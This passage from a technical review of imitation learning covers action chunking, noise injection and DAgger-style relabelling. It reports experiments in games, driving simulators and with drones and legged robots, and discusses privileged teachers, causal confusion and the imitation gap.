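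*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves a general version. If the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the learner's squared deviation from the teacher's path is at most a constant times its squared error on the demonstrations, for any T. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system and the policy. The proof also assumes that the predicted actions would stabilise some imagined system, which need not resemble the real one. The guarantee does not extend to a learner that predicts a long chunk but replans after every action.

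Robot arms often nearly meet the stability condition because a low-level controller moves the arm to each commanded position and holds it there. The paper tested chunking on Tool Hang, a precise insertion task from the robomimic benchmark, with a deterministic teacher and full state information. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded much more often when they executed slightly longer chunks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance. The car whose error grows by 20% a step would have the same problem, since eight steps without feedback would multiply the error by 4.3.

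It is less clear whether real manipulation tasks are stable enough. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, slightly changed one action in simulated tasks, replayed the remaining actions, and measured how far the robot ended up from its original path. Across twelve tasks, results for most states were inconclusive, but among the rest, errors grew more often than they shrank. At the median growth rates on three robomimic tasks, an error grows by about 24% to 50% over 24 steps. Letting the policy replan after every step rarely made the errors shrink either, and Goyal concludes that policies need explicit training in recovery. These measurements suggest that stability is a poor default assumption for tasks that involve contact. They don't refute the theorem, because its constant C allows errors to grow at first, and Goyal found that most of the growth came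 early.

Chunking may also work for a different reason. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, it mainly helps policies that see only the last frame or two to copy teachers who rely on memory. In four simulated tasks where the teacher reacted only to the current state, success generally fell as the policy executed more actions between observations. On a furniture-assembly task, the paper also used HG-DAgger, in which the teacher decides when to take over, to try to reduce compounding error directly. This changed the best chunk length much less than changing the teacher did. The paper suggests that the Tool Hang result may reflect the small training set, or a teacher that succeeded only about 70% of the time, since keeping only its successful runs could make its behaviour seem to depend on the past. These experiments used at least 200 demonstrations per task, so compounding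 error may matter more when data are scarce.

### Adding noise while the teacher demonstrates

Cloning can avoid exponential error growth if the demonstrations cover the states around the teacher's path. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for demonstrations whose states spread out smoothly in every direction. Skilled teachers rarely produce such data, but we can add disturbances through *noise injection*. The robot executes the teacher's action plus random noise, and the dataset records the action the teacher intended. The teacher then has to correct the resulting deviations. In the one-dimensional example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 spreads the states over about 0.115 on either side of zero. The two steering rules then typically differ by 0.07, compared with at most 0.0006 before.

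Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, turned this into an alternative to DAgger. Their method trains a policy on some initial demonstrations and measures how its actions differ from the teacher's. The covariance of the noise for the next batch is

s × average of (learner's action − teacher's action)(learner's action − teacher's action)ᵀ

so the disturbances are largest in the directions where the learner is least accurate. The scale s allows for the learner making larger errors when it drives than it does on demonstrations.

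DART performed as well as DAgger on four simulated walking and running robots, with a trained network as the teacher. On Humanoid, the most complex of the four, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time, mainly because DAgger retrained after every rollout. DART also kept the robot much safer during data collection. Its noise lowered the teacher's reward by only 5%, while the policies DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the teacher.

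Laskey and colleagues then had four people teach a Toyota robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle by pushing objects aside. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and 30 more under each condition. Policies trained without noise succeeded 49% of the time. Noise with s = 3 raised this to 79%, but s = 6 gave only 72%, possibly because stronger disturbances made the robot harder to control. Noise therefore improved on cloning with human teachers, but the experiment didn't compare it with DAgger. Laskey and colleagues note that noise can't help a learner that already has enough data to copy the teacher perfectly.

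*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* goes further and proves that the noise need not depend on the learner at all. Half the demonstrations are ordinary and half have random disturbances of a fixed size σ, equally strong in all directions. If the system and policies are smooth and the teacher keeps the system stable, the learner's squared deviation from the teacher's path is at most of order

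(T / σ²) × (squared error on the mixed demonstrations)

even if the system is unstable without feedback. Random disturbances spread furthest in the directions where the system amplifies them most, which are also the directions in which the learner's errors would grow fastest. The ordinary demonstrations are necessary because, with many action dimensions, disturbances of size σ almost always push the state about that far off the path. A learner trained only on disturbed runs could fit them all and still be wrong on the path itself.

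In simulations, this simple method matched DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah. On Humanoid, both sometimes did worse than simple noise, in DAgger's case because its early policies produced poor rollouts. Laskey and colleagues, however, had found that equal noise in all directions performed badly. The amount of noise may explain part of this difference, since theirs had a standard deviation of 1 in each component of the action, compared with about 0.4 for the strongest noise in the HalfCheetah tests. The recorded labels also matter, since training on the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic at that strength.

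### Adding noise to recorded corrections

Noise injection makes the robot harder for a person to control. Policy-Calibrated DAgger, the method that Wang and Kantor propose, adds the noise afterwards. The teacher takes over when the policy is about to fail, as in HG-DAgger, and the method creates disturbed copies of the recorded correction:

1. Compare the policy's predicted actions with the recorded ones to find the directions in which it errs most.
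2. Run the policy in a simulator while pulling its actions partly back towards the recorded ones. Repeat this with 13 strengths of pull, and extrapolate to estimate the policy's error without any pull.
3. Displace the recorded states by random amounts that match these estimates.
4. Use a simple controller to generate a smooth path from each displaced state back to the recorded correction, and train on the actions along it.

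Pomerleau's shifted road images relied on the same idea, but he had to choose the displacements himself.

Wang and Kantor tested the method on two simulated arms that had to reach a target through narrow gaps, starting from 500 demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task and round | Cloning | HG-DAgger | With calibrated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat three-joint arm, round 1 | 68.0 | 79.9 | 82.0 |
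| Flat three-joint arm, round 5 | 68.0 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| Engine lever, round 1 | 58.0 | 57.4 | 68.8 |
| Engine lever, round 2 | 58.0 | 58.1 | 63.4 |

On the flat arm, most of the improvement over cloning came from the corrections, and noise added an average of 2.8 points. The best fixed noise level did equally well, reaching 89.2% in round 5, but finding it required trying several. Strong noise helped in the first round and hurt in later ones, when the policy's own errors were smaller.

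On the lever task, corrections alone didn't help. Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left the teacher little time to take over. Adding noise seems to have made the few available corrections more useful, although these averages come from only three repetitions, and the gap in round 2 is smaller than its uncertainty. Both tasks used noise alongside corrections from the learner's rollouts, so the results don't show that noise can replace those corrections.

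### Errors that noise doesn't imitate

Random noise changes direction from step to step, so it may not reproduce the errors of a trained policy that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a more cautious teacher removes only a tenth of the deviation at each step. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the states then stay within about 0.23 of the centre most of the time. A learner that copies this teacher but always steers 0.1 too far to the right ends up 1.0 from the centre. Fewer than one in 100,000 of the noisy demonstration states lie that far to the right. DART's formula has the same weakness, because it treats a constant error as though it were random.

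Stronger noise would reach more distant states, but only as long as the teacher can correct for it and the system stays roughly linear. It won't reliably produce states that follow from a wrong decision, such as an arm that has gone around the wrong side of an obstacle or a gripper that has picked up the wrong object. If the learner ends up in such states and the teacher could recover from them, the teacher needs to label those states directly.

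Chunking needs no new data, so it is the easiest remedy to try when a low-level controller keeps the robot steady. For an unstable system with smooth motion and small errors, a single batch of noisy demonstrations may be enough. That batch could also give DAgger a better start, as ordinary demonstrations did for Stagger. How much DAgger's later rounds would add is unknown, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* leaves that question to future work.

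## Experiments in games and simulators

Most experiments with DAgger use simulators or games, starting with the tests that Ross and colleagues published alongside their proof in 2011.

### A racing kart, Mario and handwriting

The first test used Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game. The kart moved at a fixed speed around a track floating in space. It could fall off at any point, and the game then put it back in the middle of the track. A linear controller set the joystick position five times a second from the colours in a shrunken copy of the game image. A person labelled the images with the correct steering. Training lasted 20 rounds of one lap each, and each lap gave about 1,000 labels in a little over three minutes of play.

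Cloning didn't improve with more laps. The person's laps were nearly all alike, so the controller learned little from them about recovering from its own mistakes. SMILe, the earlier method that mixes policies at random, did better, but its controller still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's controller almost never fell after five rounds and never after 15. All three methods used the same kind of linear controller, so cloning failed because of its data, not because the controller was too simple.

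Ross and colleagues attribute SMILe's falls partly to its random switching between policies. With α = 0.1, the policy from the first round, which is a plain clone, still chooses about 11% of the actions after round 20, while the newest policy chooses only 1.5%. The kart was tested on the same track it had trained on, so the results don't show how well any of the methods would handle a new track.

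The second test, Super Mario Bros., used a new random stage for each run. The teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the results of its actions. The learner saw a grid of cells around Mario, and four linear classifiers decided whether to press left, right, jump and speed. Each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 labels. Ross and colleagues measured how far Mario got on fairly easy stages, which averaged about 4,250 units in length.

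Under the cloned policy, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumps well before it reaches one, so no demonstration shows what to do when Mario is right next to it. Once he stops, the image barely changes, and the classifiers tend to keep outputting the same actions until time runs out. In DAgger, the learner also gets stuck this way during training, but the planner labels those states, so later policies learn to get free.

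DAgger reached 3,030 units when the teacher's share of the actions halved each round, and 2,980 when the teacher acted only in the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the second version collected too many images of Mario stuck in one place. A completed stage produces about 150 labels, but a run where he stays stuck until the 60-second limit produces 300, most of them nearly identical. An occasional action from the teacher frees him and leads to more varied states. The difference is under 2%, though, and halving was the best of nine rates they tried, so the improvement may be partly luck. When the share fell by only a tenth each round, the teacher still chose about 14% of the actions in round 20, and learning was much slower.

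The third test was to read handwritten words one letter at a time. The classifier used the image of the current letter and its own prediction for the previous one. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. Cloning, which always used the correct previous letter during training, got 83.6%, and DAgger got 85.5%.

DAgger's gain is small on handwriting recognition because the learner's choices hardly affect what it sees next. The 128 pixels of each letter image stay the same whatever the learner predicted before, and only the 26 inputs that encode the previous letter can change. A wrong letter may cause an error in the next prediction, but the next image usually contains enough information for the learner to recover. The stability constant θ, which measures how strongly a change in the policy affects its own training problem, should therefore be small. This would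 also explain why SEARN worked well on handwriting even when it replaced its whole policy each round, although doing so made it unstable in Mario.

### Neural networks trained on costs

AggreVaTe, the variant of DAgger with cost labels, refits its policy to all its data after every round, which takes longer and longer with a large neural network. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, replaced the refitting with a single gradient step per round, after which the data can be thrown away. For discrete actions, the gradient is

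average over visited states of: sum over actions a of (gradient of π(a|s)) × Q_t(s, a)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in state s. A step against this gradient makes cheap actions more likely. With continuous actions it is impossible to try every action, so the method uses only the ones the policy actually took.

The theory doesn't cover neural networks, so Sun and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, with policies trained by reinforcement learning as teachers. The learner earned 25% more reward than its teacher at balancing a pole on a cart, 5.8% more at swinging up a two-link arm and 5.4% more with a two-legged walker. On a one-legged hopper it reached 97% of the teacher's reward. These results support the prediction that a learner trained on costs can outperform an imperfect teacher. However, each figure is for the best policy found so far,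 so any rounds in which performance got worse are hidden.

These control tests didn't include DAgger. Sun and colleagues compared the two methods on a different task, parsing handwritten equations by linking each symbol to the one it depends on. Their method linked 92.4% of symbols correctly with a recurrent network, which has a memory. DAgger scored 83.2%, but that figure came from an earlier study with a different type of classifier, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of cost labels. Supervised learning on the teacher's sequences scored 81.3% with the same recurrent network. With a network that had no memory, supervised learning scored 32.5% and the new method scored 85.1%. The gains over supervised learning could have come from the labels or the training states, since both changed.

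### Equal numbers of labels

DAgger usually gets more labels than cloning, which could account for some of its advantage. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of extra labels from that of DAgger itself. Its simulated robot arm pushes objects aside until it can grasp a target, often blocking its own camera. The teacher is a trained policy that always knows where every object is.

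| States in the training data | Labels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Learner's | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Teacher's | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Both, after three DAgger rounds | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Each policy had the same number of training updates, and the figures are averages over three training runs, tested on 511 new scenes. Quadrupling the number of demonstration labels raised success by 12 points, while moving the same number of labels to the learner's states raised it by 21 points. The cloned policy ran out of time in 18% of scenes, compared with 2% for the final DAgger policy.

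The table counts only the labels in each policy's training set. It leaves out the labels used to train the first learner, which has to be trained before it can visit useful states. Here that learner was presumably the clone, which used 26,373 labels. Even with those added, the second row's total is less than half of what the larger cloning run used, and success is nine points higher. Most of DAgger's gain came in the first round. The second and third rounds added about two points each, with confidence intervals that include zero.

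A fair comparison also depends on how the teacher's involvement is counted. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, limited it to 2,000 steps in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Cloning succeeded in 33% of test drives, and three DAgger variants in 58% to 61%. For HG-DAgger, the limit included steps the teacher spent only watching, so the learner got just 900 labels. The other two variants call in the teacher when the learner is uncertain. They used all 2,000 steps for labels but needed 3,600 and 9,500 steps of driving to collect them.

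Cai and colleagues' method predicts where the teacher would want to intervene and requests help there. It succeeded in 82% of drives, close to the teacher's 84%. On a grid puzzle with doors, cloning succeeded 1% of the time, the DAgger variants 20% to 42%, and the new method 63%. In these tests, choosing which states to label therefore mattered about as much as choosing between DAgger and cloning.

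DAgger doesn't always help. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) tried it on two animal-tracking tasks where cloning had scored 0%. The study collected 50 more rollouts per task, with the teacher choosing a tenth of the actions, and trained the policies further. Both scores stayed at 0%, and the policies never placed a marker. The paper concludes that the policies failed because the tasks are too hard, not because of compounding error. A single batch of rollouts is limited evidence for this, because a learner that can't get past the first stage of a task collects few labels for later stages.

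### City driving and critical states

*Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving* (Prakash, Behl and colleagues, 2020) found that standard DAgger worked poorly in CARLA, a city-driving simulator, with heavy traffic and pedestrians. The experiment started with a network trained on ten hours of a teacher's driving and ran three rounds of DAgger. The table shows the percentage of drives completed after each round.

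| States added to the data | Training conditions | New weather |
|---|---|---|
| All (standard DAgger) | 46, 46, 36 | 41, 39, 38 |
| Critical states only | 47, 50, 57 | 25, 47, 27 |
| Critical states, with the dataset kept at ten hours | 47, 60, 58 | 26, 47, 54 |
| The same, with disturbances in the original demonstrations | 47, 63, 63 | 31, 48, 60 |

Prakash and colleagues attribute the poor result to the mix of states in the data. Most driving is in a straight line, so each round adds many more ordinary states than rare ones, such as a pedestrian close to the car. A network trained on this data can have a low average error and still brake too late. Their method keeps only the states where the learner's braking differs from the teacher's by more than a threshold. From about 15 hours of rollouts, it selected about two hours in the first round and less in later rounds, as the policy improved.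 To keep the dataset at ten hours, the method deletes random parts of the original demonstrations.

They also tried other ways to choose states. The starting policy for this test completed an average of 30% of drives across four combinations of familiar and new towns and weather. Selecting states by braking error raised this to 42%, and keeping the states at turns and junctions gave 41%. Selecting the states where the network was least certain gave only 31%, because the network could be wrong about braking even when its uncertainty was low. Selecting by braking error works somewhat like the cost labels in AggreVaTe, since it gives priority to mistakes that are likely to cause a crash, but the designer has to know in advance which mistakes those are.

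DART, the noise-injection method, completed 50% of drives in the training conditions and 37% in new weather. The best single policy in this comparison, trained with selected states, completed 62% and 60%. Noise in the teacher's controls rarely brings the car dangerously close to a pedestrian, so the teacher seldom demonstrates how to respond. The teacher itself completed only about 71% of drives, partly because other cars blocked the road.

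The results also varied with the random seed. In one comparison in a new town with new weather, the model completed 26% of drives before the method was applied and 25% after. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the training with five seeds, the average rose from 14.6% to 27.0%, while standard DAgger reached 17.8%. The standard deviation between seeds was up to five points for standard DAgger, so small differences in the table may be due to the seed.

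### Solvers as teachers

For some tasks, the teacher is a program that solves a difficult optimisation problem for each label. *Sampled-DAgger*, a method from *A Fast Integrated Planning and Control Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2017), reduces this computation by using a planning controller to label only the states where the learner's output is critically wrong. Researchers have also used DAgger to train policies that guide search in optimisation solvers, though most work in that field still collects a single fixed set of labels.

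*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) measured how much the extra rounds help. In its simulated clinic, about 100 patients call one after another, and a receptionist must assign each to one of four physicians or turn them away. Urgent patients tend to call late, so a good policy keeps some appointments free. The penalty is 200 for rejecting an urgent patient and 50 for rejecting any other.

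The experiments compared three kinds of teacher. The full-information teacher plans using the actual future calls, the deterministic teacher plans for a single forecast, and the stochastic teacher plans for 5, 15 or 30 possible futures at once. Each learner was a small neural network trained on 4,000 simulated sessions, either as one batch or in 400 DAgger rounds of ten sessions.

| Teacher | Cost, one batch | Cost, DAgger | Hours, one batch | Hours, DAgger |
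|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 2,137 | 1,957 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| Deterministic | 1,962 | 1,943 | 1 | 18.3 |
| Stochastic, 5 futures | 1,758 | 1,748 | 3.8 | 17.0 |
| Stochastic, 15 futures | 1,695 | 1,694 | 12.1 | 25.8 |
| Stochastic, 30 futures | 1,679 | 1,674 | 23.7 | 45.2 |

DAgger reduced the cost by 8.5% with the full-information teacher and by less than 1% with the others. A teacher that has information about the future almost never rejects an urgent patient, so its demonstrations don't show how to handle the situations that a learner without that information gets into. DAgger makes the teacher plan again from those situations. The other teachers also lack information about the future, and their demonstrations already cover most of the states the learner will reach.

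Using a better teacher lowered the cost much more than adding rounds of DAgger. One batch from the stochastic teacher with five futures took 3.8 hours and gave a cost of 1,758, while 13.5 hours of DAgger with the full-information teacher gave 1,957. The smallest gains in the table may come from policy selection rather than DAgger's data, because Gawas and colleagues picked the best of 400 DAgger policies on validation sessions but had only one policy from each batch. Their base settings also let the teacher choose 80% of the actions in every round. If the DAgger runs used these settings, the learner controlled less of each session than it normally would, which may have limited DAgger's benefit.

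The labels didn't have to be perfect. Gawas and colleagues let the solver stop once its solution was provably within a set percentage of the optimum. Policies trained with a 2% tolerance were about as good as those trained with 1%, in roughly half the time, but a 10% tolerance made them clearly worse. Planning for only five futures also gave the best policies during the first three hours of DAgger training, because the solver could label more states. Planning for more futures gave better policies later.

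### What simulators leave out

Simulators let researchers test cause and effect. Boyalakuntla and colleagues could give two policies the same scenes, sensor failures and number of labels, and change only which states were labeled. Holding everything else constant over hundreds of trials is much harder with people or real robots.

The labels in these experiments took only computing time to produce, except those for the kart and for the handwriting, whose correct letters were already in the dataset. *ASkDAgger* (2025), which trains a robot with help from a person, reports an average of seven seconds per annotation, or about 40 seconds including the robot's work. The tasks differ, but at seven seconds each, the 111,555 labels for the object-retrieval task would take a person about 217 hours.

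Program teachers are also more consistent than people. Cai and colleagues used trained networks in place of human drivers because experiments with people are slow and their results vary widely between trials. They acknowledge that their method assumes the teacher always behaves correctly. A person may label the same image differently on different days, and most of these experiments don't include such errors.

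DAgger depends on letting an imperfect policy act, and in a simulator the resulting crashes are harmless. *Simulation and Learning for Urban Mobility* (2019) points out that, for a self-driving car, the number of training rounds corresponds directly to the number of accidents. Mario can get stuck and the kart can fall off its track as often as necessary, but on a physical system a person may have to stop the policy before it reaches the states where labels would be most useful.

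Boyalakuntla and colleagues' final policy, trained in simulation, retrieved the target in 36 of 40 trials with a real arm, compared with 38 for the teacher. They didn't test the cloned policy on the real arm, so the advantage of labelling the learner's own states has been shown only in simulation for this task.

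## Experiments with teachers who see more than the learner

The planner that taught the learner to play Mario had access to the game's internal state, and the teacher for the object-retrieval arm always had access to the location of every object. Both were *privileged teachers*, meaning that they acted on information the learner would not have when deployed. Such teachers are easy to build in a simulator because it already stores the exact position of everything in the scene.

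Robotics researchers do this in two stages. They first train or program a teacher that reads the simulator's exact state, then use DAgger to train a learner that has only cameras or joint sensors. The learner then works without the teacher, often on a real robot. This method has produced some impressive robots, but it can fail completely if the learner has to do something the teacher never needs to do, such as stop and look.

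### A driving teacher with a map

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, used this method in the driving simulator CARLA. Their teacher is a neural network that sees an overhead map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. It learned from about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. It also learned to return to its lane from random shifts and rotations of the map, much as Pomerleau's network had from shifted images. The learner sees the image from one forward camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left".

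The learner first copied the teacher on the states in the autopilot's recordings, then trained further with DAgger. Skipping the first phase gave the same final accuracy but took longer.

The teacher network has a separate output for each of four commands, so it can also label a single state with an action for every command. The table shows how often the learner completed its routes in a new town with new weather.

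| What the camera network copies | Success |
|---|---|
| The autopilot, on the autopilot's states | 20% |
| The teacher, on the autopilot's states | 16% |
| The teacher, with the learner's own rollouts added | 64% |
| The teacher, on the autopilot's states, for all commands | 96% |
| The teacher, with both additions | 100% |

Relabelling the learner's rollouts quadrupled the success rate, but adding labels for all four commands helped even more. From these labels, the learner can learn what to do if, for example, it suddenly has to turn right in the middle of a left turn. Once it had them, training on its own rollouts raised success by only one route in 25. Chen and colleagues also point out that their demonstrations lacked the noise that earlier driving systems had relied on, so the first two rows show cloning in its weakest form.

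A more obvious design predicted the map from the camera image and gave it to the driving network. It succeeded on at most 62% of the same routes, because slightly unfamiliar images produced wrong maps, which caused the driving network to make errors.

The learner was limited partly by the teacher and partly by how well it could read images. In a newer version of the simulator, with dense traffic in the new town and new weather, the learner completed 39% of drives, the teacher 45% and the autopilot 59%. On empty streets, the teacher completed every drive and the learner 70%. Rain and low sun don't change the teacher's map, so the learner probably failed on empty streets because it misread the images.

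### An acrobatic drone

In *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020) taught a four-rotor drone to fly loops, barrel rolls and a backwards loop. The teacher is a controller that repeatedly plans the next few moments of flight from the drone's exact position, speed and orientation. The learner has the desired path and a short history of motion-sensor readings and points tracked from one camera image to the next.

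Training took five rounds of DAgger with 30 simulated flights each. The simulator executed the learner's action only if it was close enough to the teacher's, which prevented early crashes. The permitted difference doubled every round, so the learner controlled more of the flight as it improved. Training also used noise injection, replacing 30% of the chosen actions with random ones to reach more varied states.

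In the simulator, the learner completed 19 of 20 runs of the longest sequence of manoeuvres. A controller of the same type as the teacher completed 14 when it had to estimate the drone's position from the onboard sensors. On the real drone, without further training, the learner completed all ten attempts at each of three manoeuvres, at accelerations of up to 3g.

The learner needed suitable inputs as well as good labels. A version that saw whole camera images completed 80% of its backwards loops against the training background and none against new backgrounds. The version with tracked points always succeeded, because the points depend more on the scene's shape than on its appearance. The learner in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) gets depth images for a similar reason, while its teacher is a planner that knows the exact 3D surroundings.

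### A blind robot that feels its way

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, taught the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk over rough ground. The teacher, trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, receives the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, along with the friction and contact forces. The learner has no camera. It receives readings from its joints and motion sensors, including a history of the last two seconds, and learns to reproduce the teacher's action and internal summary of the terrain.

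This was ordinary DAgger, with the learner producing the rollouts. When Lee and colleagues instead trained a similar network directly by reinforcement learning, it never learned to balance.

A teacher that sees a step can lift its foot in time, so its own rollouts would rarely show a foot caught against the edge. When a blind learner catches its foot, the teacher labels those states with actions that free it. The trained robot raised its left front foot by at most 12.9 cm on flat ground, but by up to 22.5 cm after hitting a step 16.8 cm high. Lee and colleagues also trained a separate network to reconstruct the terrain from the learner's internal activity, and this network's estimate of the ground height in front of the robot rose just after the collision.

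Learners with a shorter history of sensor readings failed more often on high steps, especially when the hind legs reached them. Under a steady sideways push, a learner with two seconds of history drifted 35.5% less than one with 20 milliseconds. The length of the history made little difference on smooth slopes, where the learner has less to find out.

The real robots crossed mud, snow and loose rubble, although the simulator contained only rigid ground. Two of them completed four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure. These field results are stronger evidence for the training method as a whole than for relabelling, because this study and the drone study, unlike the driving study, did not train a learner on the teacher's rollouts for comparison.

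The ANYmal follow-up *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) again used reinforcement learning to train a teacher with perfect information. *PA-LOCO* (2024) describes later learners that use depth sensors to copy a terrain-reading teacher, and one that uses onboard sensors to detect motor faults. It calls existing methods unsatisfactory for walking under disturbances and aims to improve on them.

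### Cues that work only while the teacher acts

Giving the learner extra information can also cause trouble. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A cloned policy that sees the light may learn to brake only when it is on, because the light predicts braking almost perfectly in the demonstrations, even though it is an effect of braking.

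Suppose a demonstration has 200 frames and includes one stop, during which the teacher brakes for 20 frames. The light shows whether the teacher was braking in the previous frame. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on misses the first frame of the stop and brakes for one frame too long, so it is wrong on 2 of the 200 frames, or 1%. When this policy drives, the light never comes on, so the car never stops. More demonstrations of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

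Relabelling corrects the learner's reliance on the brake light. When the learner approaches a pedestrian with the light off, the teacher labels the situation "brake". After enough of these labels, the light no longer predicts the teacher's action, but the presence of a pedestrian does.

De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the learner's input in two control tasks and three Atari games. This made cloned policies perform worse or need many more demonstrations. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward in play. They also cite a driving experiment in a video game. The policy that saw the car's past path predicted the demonstrations better but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Its training already included disturbances to the expert's driving, so noise injection didn't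 solve the problem.

DAgger improved performance on the two control tasks, but slowly. It needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and tens of thousands for the one-legged Hopper. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then searched for the subset that the teacher used. With a small number of well-chosen queries, they beat DAgger on both tasks. On the Atari games, querying the teacher was ineffective, but trying different subsets and comparing the rewards worked. They suspect that agreement with the teacher was a poor guide to the score.

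In the best-known version of this problem, a policy learns to copy its own previous action because a teacher's actions usually change little from one moment to the next. A car driven by such a policy stays stopped once it has stopped. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses this case without new rollouts, which is possible because the designer already knows that the previous action is the misleading cue.

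Researchers disagree about whether causality is the right explanation. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that this is ordinary covariate shift, a mismatch between the states seen in training and those met when running, made worse because the learner's decisions feed back into its inputs. They distinguish three regimes by what it takes to fix the problem. In the easiest, the learner's policy class contains the teacher's policy, and enough demonstrations are sufficient. In the middle regime, a simulator can correct the mismatch without further labels. In the hardest, the learner reaches states that the demonstrations don't cover at all, and it has to query the teacher. Spencer and colleagues found that the usual benchmarks were simple and realizable, so good results for cloning on them are weak evidence about harder problems.

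Both explanations support relabelling, and the practical objection is that it is expensive. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it the general but expensive remedy and notes that nobody has shown a cheaper fix to work beyond the case it was designed for. The recent cases it lists include robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

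### Hidden facts that come out later

A cloned policy can also go wrong because it treats its own actions as if the teacher had chosen them. Suppose a player opens one of two doors in each of ten rounds. One door always gives a reward of +1 and the other always gives −1. The teacher knows which door is which, so it opens the better one every time and collects a total of 10.

From the second round on, two rules fit every demonstration perfectly: opening the same door as last time, and repeating after a win but switching after a loss. Both rules give the same actions in the demonstrations because the teacher never loses. A learner that follows the first rule guesses in round one and then repeats its guess, earning 10 or −10, for an average of 0.

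If the teacher labels the learner's own rollouts, half of them begin with a loss followed by the label "switch". Only the second rule fits these labels. The learner then averages 0 in the first round and earns 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls the first learner's mistake a delusion. In the demonstrations, the teacher's choice of door was evidence about where the prize was. The learner's own choice is only a guess, but a model trained to continue the teacher's records treats it as the same kind of evidence. The paper proposes training the actions on counterfactual labels, meaning what the teacher would have done at that point. Relabelling supplies these labels. The problem disappears if no hidden fact influences the teacher's actions.

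Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, prove a general version of this result for tasks in which the learner can eventually identify the hidden fact from its history. Learners trained on their own rollouts learn to recover from their early mistakes, while those trained only on recorded demonstrations often learn to repeat their past actions. Methods that use the learner's rollouts without querying a teacher have the same advantage.

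This may explain why memory hurt the cloned drivers but helped ANYmal. The ANYmal learner received two seconds of sensor history and its own previous foot targets, which a clone might copy. But it trained on its own rollouts, so when it repeated a bad step, the teacher provided a corrective label.

### A teacher that never needs to listen

Now suppose the player opens only one door, but can first listen at the doors to find out which one has the reward, at a penalty of 0.1. The teacher already has this information, so it always opens the right door without listening and earns 1.

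The learner sees the same input at the start of every round, but half the labels are "left" and half are "right". The learner that fits them best therefore picks each door half the time and earns 0 on average, while a policy that listens first earns 0.9. More labels would still be evenly split, and a larger network would not help either, because the input doesn't show which door is correct.

DAgger's rollouts don't solve this. If the learner happens to listen in some rollouts, it learns from the teacher's labels which door to open after each sound. But the label at the start of every round is still "open a door", so the trained policy opens a door without listening and never uses what it learned.

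The original guarantee holds here, though it isn't much use. The learner disagrees with the teacher half the time, and opening the wrong door earns 2 less than opening the right one. With one decision, μTε is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the gap between the teacher's 1 and the learner's 0. The bound is measured against a teacher the learner can't match rather than against the policy that earns 0.9.

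AggreVaTe's cost labels assume that the teacher takes over after each action. Under that assumption, opening either door is worth 0 on average and listening is worth 0.9, so the learner would listen. But listening scores well only because the *teacher* then picks the right door, which it would also do after any harmless delay. If the learner could also wait, learning nothing and losing only 0.05, waiting would be worth 0.95. The learner would therefore wait, face the same choice, and wait again.

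Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between a privileged teacher's policy and the best copy of it the *imitation gap*. They prove that a learner with no limit on its policy class, trained with cross-entropy loss, ends up with

π(a | o) = average of the teacher's probability of a, over all states that look like o to the learner

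The loss for one observation depends only on this average and is lowest when the learner matches it. Relabelling can change the weight of each hidden state in the average, but the learner still can't tell those states apart.

In one of their examples, imitating the teacher works worse than picking a direction at random at the start. A goal lies at one end of a corridor, and the learner starts in the middle. The teacher walks straight to the goal. The learner sees only nearby squares, so imitating the teacher makes it step left or right at random until it sees an end. If the ends are ten squares away and the learner sees one square ahead, it takes 81 steps on average to see an end and 91 to reach the goal. Picking a direction at the start and turning back if necessary takes 19 steps on average.

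### How large the gap is in practice

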